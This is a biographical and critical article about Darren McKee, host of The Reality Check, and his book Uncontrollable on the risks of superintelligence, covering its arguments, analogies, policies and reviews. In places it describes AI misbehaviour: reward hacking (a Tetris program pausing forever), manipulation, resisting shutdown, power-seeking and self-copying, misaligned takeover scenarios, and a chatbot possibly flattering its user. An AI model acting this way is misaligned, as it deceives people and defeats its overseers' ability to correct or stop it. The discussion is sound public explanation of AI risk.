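# Darren McKee: Canadian policy adviser, skeptic podcaster and author on AI risk

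## Education, policy work and The Reality Check podcast

Darren McKee is a Canadian policy adviser and a long-time host of the science podcast The Reality Check. He regards AI as a possible threat to humanity, and in November 2023 he published *Uncontrollable: The Threat of Artificial Superintelligence and the Race to Save the World* for readers with no background in science or technology. He had trained in psychology and public administration, not computer science, and had by then spent fifteen years on the podcast, which critically examines alarming claims. Much of the biographical information about him comes from his own statements in profiles and interviews.

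Some terms recur throughout McKee's work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is more capable than AGI, but writers disagree about how much more. It is usually defined as an intellect far beyond any human's, while McKee's working definition is less demanding and requires only that a system do any intellectual task at least as well as a human expert. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so a catastrophe can qualify even if some people survive it.

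McKee is also involved in two movements, scientific skepticism and effective altruism. Scientific skeptics test popular and paranormal claims against evidence, and have a loose network of clubs, conferences and podcasts. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and they took up AI risk early. The host biographies in The Reality Check's *About* mention McKee's talks on effective altruism. In late 2023 he was worried about extinction from AI and was still buying anti-malarial bed nets, a favourite cause of effective altruists.

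### Education and policy work

McKee earned a Bachelor of Science in 2003 and a Master of Public Administration in 2008, both at Queen's University in Ontario, according to the student newspaper's article on his book, The Queen's Journal's *Artificial intelligence is evolving; we aren't keeping up*. Foresight Institute's *Darren McKee*, a profile in his own words, says that the public administration degree had a concentration in global governance. It also lists a Master of Science in experimental psychology, without a university or year. The Queen's Journal lists degrees beside McKee's name, as a university paper does for its own alumni, but not this one, so he may well have earned it elsewhere.

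In the same profile McKee claims "two academic publications" but gives no titles, journals or dates, and they remain unidentified. He also co-wrote a chapter on AI and autonomy for *Westworld Psychology*, a collection about the HBO television series *Westworld*. He dates it to 2021, which appears to be a mistake. WGLT (2019), a public radio station in Illinois, discussed the collection as a new book in February 2019 with two psychologists who had also contributed to it.

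McKee describes himself as a senior policy adviser with more than 15 years' experience in fields that include science and technology, behavioural science and foresight. His public biographies don't name a department or other employer. This is not unusual in policy work, but it means outsiders can't tell which decisions he advised on or whether his job ever involved AI.

### Strategic foresight

McKee told Spencer Greenberg, host of the Clearer Thinking podcast, "I was a foresight analyst for a while" in the episode *We can't mitigate AI risks we've never imagined* (2023). Strategic foresight is a way of planning that explores several plausible futures without predicting which will happen. Forecasting gives a probability for a specific event by a specific date, such as an 80 per cent chance of rain tomorrow, and the forecast can then be checked against what happens. McKee wants more such predictions,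 but he worries that they rely on past cases. Insurers can price policies using records of earlier car crashes and illnesses, but no such record exists for AGI. On advanced AI, he said, "everyone is kind of guessing", though he thinks some guesses are better than others.

Foresight begins by loosening the question. McKee sorts futures by what he calls the "Five P Rule":

- Possible futures are the widest set, taking in anything that could happen at all.
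- Plausible futures are those that seem as though they could happen. Most foresight work takes place here.
- Probable futures are the most likely ones.
- Preferred futures are the ones people want.
- Preventable futures are the ones people do not want.

The first three labels describe how likely a future is, and the others describe whether people want it. A future can be both probable and unwanted, and a policy adviser presumably most needs to notice that combination.

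An analyst can then work backwards from an imagined outcome. McKee's example is the arrival of AGI. The analyst asks what would have had to happen first for AGI to arrive in ten years, then asks the same for twenty and thirty years and compares the answers. A person who cannot tell the ten-year story has to say which step is missing, and in doing so may uncover an assumption they did not know they held. Greenberg compared this to a planning exercise in which a team supposes that its project has failed and asks why. McKee knew that exercise as a pre-mortem and said he used it.

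The analyst can also work forwards, through first-, second- and third-order effects. McKee's example was DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, whose first version had attracted attention a couple of years before the interview. If the tool becomes popular, the immediate effect is that more people can make pictures. The world might then simply have more art, or artists might find less work because more people are producing images, and more easily. McKee then asks "what if that happens?" and leaves the next round open. An analyst might ask at that point whether fewer people would train as illustrators, and how that would affect art schools. The analyst assigns no probabilities to these steps, and only afterwards goes back over the chain with data to ask whether a government should have a policy ready, either to bring about a future it prefers or to reduce a risk.

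Greenberg objected that the method produces many scenarios and no good way to rank them. McKee largely agreed, saying that with an open mind "very little ends up not being plausible". He gave an example from his book. Someone who predicted in 2006 that within 15 years a government would give out free marijuana to get people vaccinated in a pandemic would have sounded ridiculous, but McKee says it happened in Washington State. He could suggest only history and trend lines for ranking scenarios, and he granted that foresight "doesn't lead to obvious policy recommendations". He sees its value in exposing biases that people bring to a question without noticing. Participants may leave an exercise of two or three hours feeling that they know less than before. A longer exercise, over weeks or months, can restore some confidence as certain scenarios come to look likelier or easier to do something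 about.

A foresight exercise that commits to no probabilities has another weakness, which the interview does not cover. It is very hard to prove wrong, so it is also hard to judge whether it was done well. A forecast, by contrast, can fail publicly, and forecasters can lose credibility when their forecasts keep failing.

McKee argues that the effort is still worthwhile because people are bad at anticipating what they have not recently seen. He cites *The Economist*'s annual preview for 2020, which he says mentioned neither COVID-19 nor any other pandemic. The disease had no name when the issue went to press, so its absence proves little. It is more telling that a professional team left out pandemics altogether, given that epidemiologists had long said another was a matter of time.

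He also denies that uncertainty excuses inaction. He argues that people who decline to take a view on AI end up behaving exactly like those who think nothing needs doing, and so support that policy whether or not they mean to. Greenberg replied that nobody can attend to everything and that sticking with the default is often sensible. McKee accepted this and said he did not mean to condemn anyone. The concession weakens his case, because his argument about neutrality applies equally to every neglected problem. He needs evidence about AI itself to show that it deserves attention ahead of the others.

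### The Reality Check

McKee's policy work is mostly out of public view, but The Reality Check has released more than 700 episodes since 2008. The podcast grew out of the Ottawa Skeptics, a local club. The club's self-description in Humanist Canada's *Ottawa Skeptics* states a single bias: "Science is the best method for determining objective truth." The club investigates reports of the paranormal, conspiracy theories and alternative medicine, and holds monthly talks in a pub.

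The show began in August 2008, shortly before McKee joined. The Reality Check's founding notice, *Announcing New Ottawa Skeptics Podcast*, names Adam, Catherine and Xander, who had met with the writer every Thursday night for a month to record about an hour of talk on science news. The notice is unsigned, but the writer was presumably Jonathan Abrams of the Ottawa Skeptics, the "Jon" of the early episodes. McKee had joined by 16 October, when the episode notes (The Reality Check, 2008) list his essay on the misuse of the word "energy". By early November he was one of five regulars.

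Early episodes closed with a logical fallacy of the week and a science myth of the week. The crew soon tried something shorter, and the format settled. A blogger who followed the show timed it at 31 minutes, give or take six (*The Reality Check reaches 500 episodes*, Canadian Atheist, 2018). Episodes usually had three segments. In each, one host presented research on a question they had chosen, and the panel then discussed it. By 2018 the hosts were McKee, Adam Gardner, Cristina Roach and Pat Roach, who was also the producer. The Roaches also recorded parodies of pop songs, including a version of TLC's "Shoop" about Gwyneth Paltrow's wellness company, Goop (*Ottawa Skeptics podcast The Reality Check celebrates its 400th episode*, Canadian Atheist, 2016).

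McKee's early segments covered typical topics for a skeptics' show. In July 2009 he went through the most popular claims of moon-landing deniers (The Reality Check, 2009). That April he had explained the basics of climate change for Earth Day and, in the same week, warned listeners about the coming "singularity", an early sign of the interest that led to his book. Many later segments complicate an accepted view instead of debunking a false one. Around the 700th episode, McKee asked what the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, remembered mainly for a mistaken theory of inheritance, had got right. Another segment examined whether meditation can do harm, and another discussed Jevons' paradox, the idea that using a resource more efficiently can lead people to consume more of it.

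That second habit bears on the rest of McKee's career. The hosts devoted their 500th episode to unlikely stories that had turned out to be true or probably true, despite skeptics' reputation for dismissing whatever sounds outlandish. The claim that AI could end humanity also sounds outlandish, and when McKee told Greenberg why people dismiss AI risk, he cited a fallacy from skeptics' own list, the argument from personal incredulity, which concludes that something cannot be true because one cannot imagine it. His point is sound, but it only removes a bad reason for disbelief. The person making the extraordinary claim still has the burden of proof, as skeptics also insist.

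The podcast's audience is harder to establish, because the figures are the show's own. In a press release, The Reality Check (2012) announced that it had reached its millionth download that October and had more than 30,000 listeners a month. The total passed 2 million by January 2015, according to The Reality Check's *Media* page. Later releases gave 3.5 million in June 2018 and 4.3 million in September 2020, and McKee's introduction on Clearer Thinking in December 2023 put it at over 4.5 million. By these figures, downloads averaged about 37,000 a month between late 2012 and early 2015, or roughly 8,500 an episode for a weekly show. The "listeners" of 2012 may therefore have been downloads, with a regular listener counted four times a month. From 2020 to 2023 the average was only about 5,000 downloads a month, so either the audience had shrunk a good deal or nobody had updated the total.

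The "award-winning" in McKee's biographies refers to an easily confirmed prize. In 2018 The Reality Check won the science and technology category for best online talk show at the Online Radio Awards, run by the audio streaming service Mixcloud. Malt (2018), in *Mixcloud's Online radio Awards dished out*, lists it among 29 winners. Judges chose these winners, and listeners voted for a separate prize. The Reality Check (2018) emphasized that it had beaten StarTalk, astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson's podcast. The winners came from several countries, which probably explains why McKee calls the award international.

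CBC Radio and the Ottawa station CFRA have featured the show, and the hosts have recorded before live audiences at skeptics' conferences. The first 600 episodes took twelve years, roughly one a week, but the next 128 took more than five. Pat and Cristina Roach now return only as guests, so McKee and Gardner host the show themselves. In spring 2026, The Reality Check (2026) released an episode every two to four weeks. In the 15 May episode, McKee explained how windy it is on other planets.

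## How McKee came to write a book about AI risk

McKee announced in June 2022 that he was writing a book about AI. He had by then been interested in the subject for at least 13 years, since his podcast segment on the singularity. His chapter on AI and autonomy in *Westworld Psychology* came out in November 2018, going by the library record for another chapter in the book (Erickson and Weatherford, 2018).

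McKee introduced himself on the forum LessWrong as a "long time EA/Rationalist, first time poster". EA stands for effective altruism. The rationalists are a community, centred on LessWrong, who try to reason more accurately, and many of them worried about superintelligence long before most computer scientists did. By his own account, McKee had known the arguments for years as a reader, but he joined the forum's discussion only once he had a draft to show. He told The Queen's Journal that he began writing because AI was improving quickly and the public seemed unaware of it.

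### The draft announcement

McKee announced the book in a LessWrong post, *FYI* (2022), more than five months before ChatGPT was released. He was 30,000 words into a draft about the threat of AI for a general audience. He then copied the post to the Effective Altruism Forum, where it is dated 17 June 2022.

The date fits poorly with McKee's (2023) statement in August 2023, in *Seeking Input to AI Safety Book for non-technical audience*, that he had started "last June". If he started on 1 June 2022, he wrote at least 1,750 words a day for two and a half weeks, on what he called a side project. That is possible, but he more likely began earlier and later misremembered the month he went public as the month he started.

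The plan had three parts. McKee would first argue that AGI and then superintelligence would arrive soon, and that people might not be able to control them. He would then give a comprehensive list of objections with his replies, and finally discuss what to do. He summed up by saying that superintelligence was "probably coming soon" and "might be coming for you".

He knew that good books on the subject existed already, and listed *Superintelligence*, *Human Compatible*, *The Precipice*, *The Alignment Problem* and *Life 3.0*. But he said that most of them were not meant for a general audience, and he thought that readers want new books and that the older ones were going out of date. *Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, was an exception to the first point, since it had been a bestseller. McKee was less careful when he promoted the finished book. In Writers N Authors' *A compelling interview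 with Darren McKee*, he said that nobody had written a book for general readers devoted entirely to the risks of advanced AI. *Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, comes close. So does *Surviving AI*, a book on superintelligence by Calum Chace, who later interviewed McKee for the podcast London Futurists. The gap was narrower than McKee claimed, and consisted of the lack of a current book for readers with no knowledge of science.

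McKee offered three qualifications for writing the book: he had spent 14 years explaining things on The Reality Check, he had spent 14 years doing so as a policy analyst, and he was already writing and determined to finish. He had waited to announce the book until the draft was well advanced, to prove to himself that he could do it, and he hoped that a public promise would keep him going. None of this is expertise in AI, as a reader complained beneath the release notice on Doppler, an Ontario local news site, titled *New beginner-friendly book on AI risk and safety*. That lack of expertise matters less for a book that explains other people's arguments than it would for original research, but McKee depended on specialists to catch his mistakes.

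He asked the forum for a research assistant, expert reviewers and an introduction to a literary agent, John Brockman, perhaps through Tegmark. He was also waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on threats to humanity's long-term prospects and is closely tied to effective altruism. The fund's list of grants in *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang, Habryka and colleagues, 2023) shows $50,000 for McKee's book in August 2022, in a one-line entry that gives no reasons. The fund also backed other attempts to reach the public that year, including $5,000 for a lay reader's guide to AI safety researchers and $100,000 for a video game about why an AI might resist being switched off.

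In a 2023 comment on LessWrong, McKee argued that a large donor should have spent up to $1 million several years earlier on five to ten accessible books about AI, biological threats and similar dangers. He said that he too had misjudged how much time there was and should have started sooner.

### Could a popular book do harm?

The announcement also raised the possibility that publicity would make matters worse. McKee took the worry seriously but thought the book's effect would more likely be "neutral to good". Several readers pressed him on it.

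One person did not see why informing the public would help at all. McKee replied that some people would care about AI risk if they knew more about it, that their concern would attract the interest of people with more power, and that those people would increase funding for AI safety or governance. He added that the book might also draw people into the field, including into non-technical work.

Another reader doubted the last link in that chain, because extra research money might go to dead ends or dilute the good work. The same reader raised the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the one who does tends to be the most optimistic about the action, even if most of the others think it unwise. An author who decides alone to publicise a danger is in that position. McKee agreed that the book had to convey urgency without pushing people into acting rashly, and he said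 that credibility was key. A third commenter countered that earlier attempts to explain the risk had plainly fallen short and that excessive caution was a risk too. A safety researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute offered to read the draft.

This exchange affects how much weight to give McKee's best-known line in the post. He asked himself whether the book was a long shot, since most books have little impact, and answered, "Yes. Now is the time for longshots." A long shot is worth taking if little is lost when it fails. If the book could also do damage, a small chance of success is not enough to justify it, and the argument depends on McKee's judgement that harm was unlikely. He gave no evidence for that judgement, though his willingness to take criticism before publication was a reasonable precaution.

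By the time the book came out, his idea of how it would help had changed. His 2022 plan was for readers' concern to eventually bring in money for research. In 2023 he told Writers N Authors that the most effective thing readers could do was probably to engage their political representatives, which meant seeking regulation directly.

### From "coming soon" to uncertainty

The tone changed too. McKee announced the book's release on 25 November 2023 in *Announcing New Beginner-friendly Book on AI Safety and Risk*, and this time his summary did not say that superintelligence was coming soon. He wrote that AI was improving rapidly and that people "may not be able to fully align or control" advanced systems. Because there was "great uncertainty", he wrote, they should act prudently and immediately. He added that the book "tries to be hopeful".

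He was no less worried than before. He made the comment about misjudging the time available in the same year, when he was hurrying to finish the book. In 2023 he told another forum user that the book "likely won't be as alarmist" as that user's post, but would still convey the urgency. He seems to have decided, as a former foresight analyst might, that he could defend a claim about risk more easily than a prediction about dates. The finished book has one chapter on timelines and another on risk, so a reader can reject one argument and still consider the other.

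McKee wrote that he had hoped to "throw a brick through the overton window", meaning the range of opinions that people can voice in public without seeming extreme. But others made AI risk a respectable subject before he finished the book, which came out late in 2023. He no longer had to persuade readers to take the subject seriously, and could spend more of the book explaining it.

McKee kept the closing part on what to do from his original plan, as well as replies to common objections, one of them headed "Can't we just shut it off?" However, he gave up trying to be exhaustive, and told Clearer Thinking that he "didn't have time to explore everything". He mentions the danger that a few people might use AI to gain enormous power but does not give it a chapter. He wrote about a paragraph on consciousness, on the grounds that an AI, like a virus, could do harm without being conscious.

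His new opening was about human intelligence and what it has built, and hardly mentioned AI. When he asked for suggestions in August 2023, one reader advised him to spend less effort on the power of intelligence and more on why an AI would turn on people instead of doing what its programmers wanted. McKee kept the opening. He replied that many people he met were stuck on *how* an AI could do harm, and that in some polls two thirds or three quarters of people already thought AI might harm humanity, so it was unclear who needed to hear which argument.

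### Writing for people with no science background

McKee expected forum members to learn little from the book. He wrote it for their friends and relatives, for policy makers and for anyone curious who had no scientific training. He later described his target reader as someone with no background in science who would read a non-fiction book about AI, and said that many influential people fit this description. He reasoned that a book written for scientists might lose everyone else, while an engaging general book was unlikely to lose scientists.

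McKee's first rule was to avoid jargon. In 2022 he promised to explain the orthogonality thesis without using the word "orthogonal". The thesis holds that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent system could pursue almost any aim, including a harmful or pointless one. The finished book includes the idea without naming it. He likewise covered conditional and Bayesian probability without naming them, using weather forecasts because he thought they were the probabilities most people encounter most often.

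He also introduced general ideas before applying them to AI. McKee told Clearer Thinking that he would look at a dispute among AI safety researchers, work out the general idea beneath it, and open a chapter with that idea in an everyday setting. To explain reward hacking, in which a system meets the measure of success without achieving what the measure was for, he began with a host who stuffs clutter into a closet before guests arrive. Readers have therefore already accepted the principle when he turns to AI. The technique teaches well, but it can also persuade readers that a claim is true of AI when the example has only shown what the claim means.

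McKee tried his examples on different people and gave drafts to acquaintances who knew nothing about AI safety. He favoured familiar subjects, such as food, music and childhood. He dropped the academic habit of listing what one is *not* saying, because most people don't do this. Each chapter opens with a short overview and closes with four to eight key messages, a device he had seen in *Life 3.0*. He kept the hardest passage, which explains how image generators work, because he thought readers needed to see why nobody fully understands these systems, not just be told so.

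Readers from outside the field can point out where a text is confusing, but they can't tell whether it is correct. McKee relied for accuracy on his reading, including *Life 3.0* and *Human Compatible*, on podcasts such as the Future of Life Institute's, and on whatever feedback he got from specialists.

AI kept changing while McKee wrote the book. He joked to friends that he wasn't writing about birds, which hardly change from year to year, let alone in a month. When a forum user suggested putting the text online and updating it, he replied that he did not think this was the best way to reach a broad audience. He first aimed to publish in October 2023, then in November.

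### The title and cover

McKee chose the title *Uncontrollable* to draw attention to how serious the problem was. He considered adding a question mark, but told Clearer Thinking that all knowledge is uncertain anyway and that the word alone conveyed the idea most quickly. He also noted that the subtitle uses the word "threat", which does not imply certainty. He deliberately kept a big robot head or a glowing eye off the cover. Robots hardly figure in the book, because he does not think an AI needs a body to be dangerous.

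Some readers still found the result too alarming. Beneath the release announcement, McKee told one of them that a title and cover have to be intriguing and quickly understood, and that whatever attracts some people will put off others. He also defended the alarm, saying that safety researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies believed the technology could lead to extinction, which he called "an alarming fact about the world". He described the inside of the book as "more nuanced and cautious".

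The defence is only partly convincing. The executives' warnings support the word "threat", but they do not show that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. McKee himself presents that as a possibility in the book, and far more people will see the cover than read the chapters that qualify it. Still, a cautiously titled book that nobody picked up would have failed by his own standard, since he was writing for people who were not already looking for one on the subject.

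### Publication

*Uncontrollable* came out on 17 November 2023, seventeen months after the announcement. McKee almost certainly published it himself. In 2022 he had intended to find an agent, and he later advised another writer that finishing a book without one is risky if you want a publisher to take it. His release announcement mentions Amazon's online shops but no publisher, and a catalogue entry gives an ISBN but no publisher. He was also still inviting suggestions for the text in August, about three months before publication, whereas a conventional publisher commonly needs about a year after receiving a manuscript. Self-publishing would have let him keep the book current, but without a publisher's editors and marketing. An audiobook, narrated by McKee, soon followed.

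Tegmark, who McKee had hoped would help him find an agent, endorsed the book on its front cover. London Futurists' *What is your p(doom)?* reproduces his quote, which calls the book "captivating, balanced and remarkably up-to-date". William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, called it the "most accessible and engaging introduction to the risks of AI" he had read. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control superintelligence, also wrote a blurb. Their praise is good evidence that McKee represented their concerns fairly, but weaker evidence that the book works for beginners, because none of the three was a beginner and all were worried about AI before they read it.

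The Reality Check helped to launch the book. On 21 November 2023, four days after publication, it released McKee and Adam Gardner's interview with Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on the neural networks behind modern AI. According to The Reality Check (2023), they discussed Bengio's career, why advanced AI could be harmful, and whether it is risky to release powerful models openly for anyone to use and modify. The interview let listeners hear the concern from someone with the technical authority that McKee lacked. An episode about the book followed on 26 November. On 23 December the other hosts interviewed McKee about the difficulties of writing a first book. By then the show was describing the book as "critically acclaimed". The Reality Check ran the Bengio interview again in November 2025.

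## What Uncontrollable argues and where critics disagree

McKee builds the argument of *Uncontrollable* from four claims:

1. AI capabilities are rising fast, and superintelligence may arrive within a few decades or much sooner.
2. Nobody knows how to align such a system, which in McKee's usage means getting it to do what we want in the way we want.
3. People may also be unable to control it, meaning that they could not stop it if it did something else.
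4. Nobody knows when this will happen or how badly it could go, and societies take years to organise against a threat, so they should start preparing now.

McKee told Clearer Thinking that the danger depends on several problems occurring together. If an AI were aligned, people would hardly need to control it. If they could reliably control it, misalignment would matter less because they could stop the damage. If capabilities rose slowly, researchers would have time to work on both alignment and control. He therefore thinks solving "any major one plank" would go a long way towards solving the others.

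An example with invented numbers shows why this is encouraging. Suppose superintelligence has an 80 per cent chance of arriving within 30 years, a 50 per cent chance of being misaligned if it arrives, and a 50 per cent chance of escaping control if it is misaligned. The chance of all three is 20 per cent, and halving any one of the probabilities halves that total. Sceptics can use the same arithmetic, since the chance of all three can't exceed the chance of the least likely step. But the steps also affect each other. Companies racing to release a product may skimp on both alignment and control, and a capable misaligned system might try to defeat the controls.

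McKee's claim fails for misuse, because an AI system that obeyed its owner perfectly and had a working off switch could still help that owner make a bioweapon or dominate a country. In his interview with Writers N Authors, he lists misuse by bad actors as one of the main risks, along with accidents and AI systems that seek power for themselves. When Greenberg raised the danger of a few people using obedient AI to rule everyone else, McKee agreed that there are "multiple alignment problems" and that solving the technical one would leave open who decides what AI is for. He said that nobody elected the heads of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. In a passage from page 15 of the book, which he posted on LessWrong in *Darren McKee's Shortform*, he warns that small groups now largely decide how AI develops and will continue to do so if readers don't engage.

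### The everyday analogies

McKee uses cookies to show how much intelligence can do. As far as anyone knows, only humans have ever baked them. A baker depends on people who worked out how to farm wheat, refine sugar and keep an oven at a steady heat. The same ability to understand and rearrange the world produced cars and computers. The Charlatan, Carleton University's student newspaper, found the example eccentric, but it is easy to remember. McKee then asks what a somewhat more insightful AI might discover. He mentions the finding that Wi-Fi signals can reveal where people are in a room, which nobody could guard against before somebody thought of it. He also points out that a four-year-old can't imagine what they will be able to do at thirty, and that McKee himself would certainly lose to the best chess program but couldn't say how.

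The cookie example leaves out how long people took to learn to bake them. Bakers inherited thousands of years of trial and error, and thinking faster would not have sped up the growth of their wheat. An AI that needed to run experiments would also have to wait for some of them to finish, so how quickly it could gain power would not depend on its intelligence alone.

The host who hides clutter before a party illustrates reward hacking. McKee's example from AI is a program that was told to play Tetris without losing and paused the game forever, which met the instruction but defeated its purpose. Unlike the host, who knows what a clean house is, the program had no concept of what its programmer wanted.

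McKee compares deciding whose values an AI should have to four friends ordering pizza. One wants pepperoni, another wants no meat, and somebody objects to the restaurant. He adds that people's own preferences change as they grow up, and that countries differ even more than friends do. He offers no solution beyond more conversation, preferably democratic, and hopes that humanity can "muddle through" as it often has, though he wouldn't bet on it. Unlike the friends, who can order something different next week, people might not get another chance to choose a superintelligence's aims.

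McKee's smartphone and internet analogies are about control. You choose your phone, but you can't easily do without one, use it without accepting the user agreements, or get much from it offline. He expects AI to follow the same course, with people welcoming it because it is useful and profitable, and reorganising their work around it until it is too hard to give up.

McKee uses the internet as an example to dispute the idea that someone could just switch off a dangerous AI. Commerce, hospitals and city services all depend on the internet, and it has no central off switch. To build one, governments and businesses would have to agree in advance on when to use it, and the switch would be an obvious target for terrorists. The network would also be technically hard to shut down, because engineers designed it to keep working when parts of it fail. An advanced AI might likewise run on many servers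 in several countries, with no single authority over them all.

The comparison slightly overstates the difficulty. Egypt's government cut off nearly all of the country's internet access for several days in 2011, so a state can shut off the internet within its borders if it accepts the consequences. Greenberg objected instead that the internet has no goals, while a smart agent might have reasons to subvert the people trying to stop it. McKee agreed, calling his analogies "mental stepping stones", and said that the difference should make people more worried, whether an AI really has goals or merely acts as if it does.

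That reply is reasonable, but it changes what the analogy can prove. The internet shows that people may not *want* to switch off a technology they depend on, but it is not evidence that an AI would resist being switched off. For that claim, McKee needs evidence about AI systems. He had some in 2023, mainly cases of AI systems behaving manipulatively in simulated settings. Such simulations can show that a system is able to manipulate people, but not that it would do so to avoid being switched off.

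### Asimov's laws and the surgery example

McKee devotes a chapter to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics to argue that simple rules won't make an AI safe. Under the First Law, a robot must not harm a human or let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. McKee calls the laws "not even remotely viable". One of his examples is surgery, where it is unclear whether a robot that must not harm people could cut someone open to remove a tumour.

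Peter McCluskey (2025), who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, disputes this example in the most detailed review of the book, but he calls *Uncontrollable* "by far the best introduction to AI risk" for beginners. Fourteen months after publication, he found nothing in it that was clearly obsolete. He already knew nearly everything in it, but it prompted him to rethink questions he had neglected for years. He estimates that its flaws, mostly overconfidence, make it perhaps 10 per cent less valuable than a hypothetical ideal book.

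McCluskey rightly thinks that current AI models already have enough common sense to answer McKee's question about surgery wisely. Researchers once feared that they would have to program something like Asimov's Three Laws into a machine before it could understand words such as "harm". Language models learned what the words mean first. McCluskey says that they now understand Asimov's laws better than 90 per cent of people do, while their developers can still at least partly change their goals.

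However, a model could know exactly what people want and still do something else, like the host with the full closet. McCluskey has lingering doubts about this himself. A model first learns to predict text, and developers then train other aims into it, which can conflict. He isn't sure that developers can thoroughly replace the original aim or that companies will care enough to resolve the conflicts. McKee's example is dated, but the criticism doesn't refute his conclusion that a rule alone won't secure good behaviour.

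McCluskey worries more about the First Law's ban on inaction. An AI that took it seriously would move most of the world's resources from things like beer, skiing and fancy churches to curing cancer and depression. When he asked Claude about this in the abstract, it predicted that future AIs would apply the law much as an average person would. After he pressed it, it agreed that harm reduction might take "well over 90%" of rich countries' GDP, and he wondered whether it was just telling him what he wanted to hear. That seems likely, so the conversation is better evidence that a model's reading of a rule can shift under pressure than of what an AI with real power would do. McCluskey would rank obeying orders above avoiding harm, which would let people keep spending on things like skiing but bring back the question of who gives the orders.

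### From misalignment to extinction

McCluskey's most serious criticism is that McKee "doesn't quite explain how misalignment implies extinction". If he had only the book to go on, he would expect a large risk that people end up safe but idle, like the passengers in the film *WALL-E*, and would be puzzled that McKee and many experts talk about extinction. He excuses the omission because the topic is tricky and because few upcoming decisions depend on whether AI would treat people like pets or the way humans treated the Neanderthals.

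The missing step is to show that an AI would have both a reason to get rid of people and the means to do it. McKee supplies part of the reason when he discusses systems that manipulate humans, make money for themselves or copy themselves. An AI could reach almost any goal more easily if it had more resources and no one could switch it off, so a misaligned AI might well try to take power from people. But it wouldn't have to kill them once they could no longer interfere. To explain extinction, McKee would have to add that an AI might use the land, energy and other resources that people need to live, or might kill people to stop them from regaining power.

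Much of McKee's case doesn't need that step. A catastrophe can be existential even if people survive it, and a future as well-kept pets would probably qualify. But McCluskey is too generous in saying that little depends on the difference between that future and extinction. People might accept some risk of a comfortable but disappointing future in exchange for cures and longer lives. They would be much less willing to take the same risk of everyone dying, so the difference affects how much they should give up to slow AI down.

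As he thought this through, McCluskey lowered his probability of human extinction this century from 15 to 12 per cent and raised his probability of a safe but disappointing future to 10 per cent.

### Timelines and the size of the risk

According to McCluskey, McKee starts the book by predicting superintelligence in ten years, but later says it might take ten or thirty. Counting from publication, that means 2033 or 2053. McCluskey thinks the inconsistency reflects the uncertainty among experts fairly well.

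McKee had no single reliable guide to these dates, so he combined expert surveys, the views of prominent researchers on both sides, and the forecasting site Metaculus, where in late 2023 the predicted date for AGI was around 2030 or earlier. He also uses the Wright brothers to show that experts can be far too cautious. One of the brothers said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and two months before they flew in 1903, *The New York Times* suggested that it would take one to ten million years. This example is a good reason to distrust confident dates but not to prefer early ones, because experts have also been too optimistic. In 1965, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines could do any work a man could do.

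Newer forecasts make McKee's look cautious. In January 2025, McCluskey noticed that leading AI companies were increasingly confident of having superintelligence within five years, and he asked whether they knew more than other experts or had been selected for optimism. That September, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and founder of the AI Futures Project, told Luisa Rodriguez that AGI could arrive by 2029. His scenario *AI 2027* describes rapid progress to superintelligence, sped up by competition between the United States and China, that could end in a takeover by misaligned AI. AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence, but only slightly lower on McKee's definition of superintelligence, which requires only expert-level ability. If Kokotajlo is right, even the earliest of McKee's dates may be too late.

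The comparison depends on that undemanding definition, which McCluskey also criticises. At one point McKee describes superintelligence as "more intelligent than most of us", although he clearly means something that might be powerful enough to destroy the world. A weaker definition makes it easier to believe that superintelligence is near, but harder to see why it would be uncontrollable, since human experts don't take over the world. McKee can partly explain the danger by pointing to AI's speed and its potential for new insights, and a company could run many copies of an expert-level system, but he has to add these arguments to the definition.

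His estimate of the danger is less clear. The Charlatan quotes a "10 percent chance" of human extinction from the chapter on risk, but the quotation is only a fragment, and McKee may be reporting AI experts' figure rather than his own. In January 2024, he discussed with London Futurists his p(doom), meaning his probability that superintelligence proves catastrophic, and the date by which he thinks superintelligence is 50 per cent likely to exist. The episode's published description gives neither.

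McKee argues for early preparation without relying on an exact probability of disaster. He told Clearer Thinking that even a one to ten per cent chance of great harm should affect what people do, and he asked whether they would rather be overprepared or underprepared. The answer depends on how much people would have to give up to prepare, which differs greatly between testing a model and banning it. His stronger argument is that if countries need 10 or 20 years to organise themselves, they should begin now even if the danger is 20 years away. But if Kokotajlo is right, 10 or 20 years is far too long, and people would need either much quicker measures or a way to slow AI down.

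### The policies and the problem of sudden leaps

McKee wants governments to promote what he calls safe AI innovation. In the book and interviews he proposes that:

- auditors and evaluators test powerful models, and companies disclose more about them and guard them better against theft;
- developers of advanced systems need a licence;
- companies are liable for harm that their models cause;
- companies label AI-generated content;
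- governments track powerful AI chips, including who has them and how they use them;
- companies pass safety checks before they train a model, as well as before they release it;
- companies predict in advance what a model will be able to do;
- governments pay for much more safety research, as part of a "moonshot" to develop safe, advanced AI within the decade.

Most of this was standard at the time. The 2023 literature review *Advanced AI Governance* lists licensing, safety practices inside laboratories and controls on the inputs to AI among existing proposals. McKee also argues that many such measures help with present harms, such as algorithmic bias, as well as future ones. He suggests that people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones each list 5 to 15 proposals, then work together on those that appear on both lists. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's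 AI Action Plan, made a similar case in a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, favouring "robust" measures that people are unlikely to regret whatever happens. Such measures are easier to pass, but they may be too weak for the worst cases, since people rarely regret a rule that burdens them little.

Greenberg doubted that any of these rules would prevent AGI or even reveal that it was about to arrive. A new model might suddenly become far more capable, he said, and tests that worked on earlier models might stop working. This had already happened on a smaller scale, when models trained to imitate text turned out to do simple mathematics and write code, abilities nobody had thought to measure in earlier versions.

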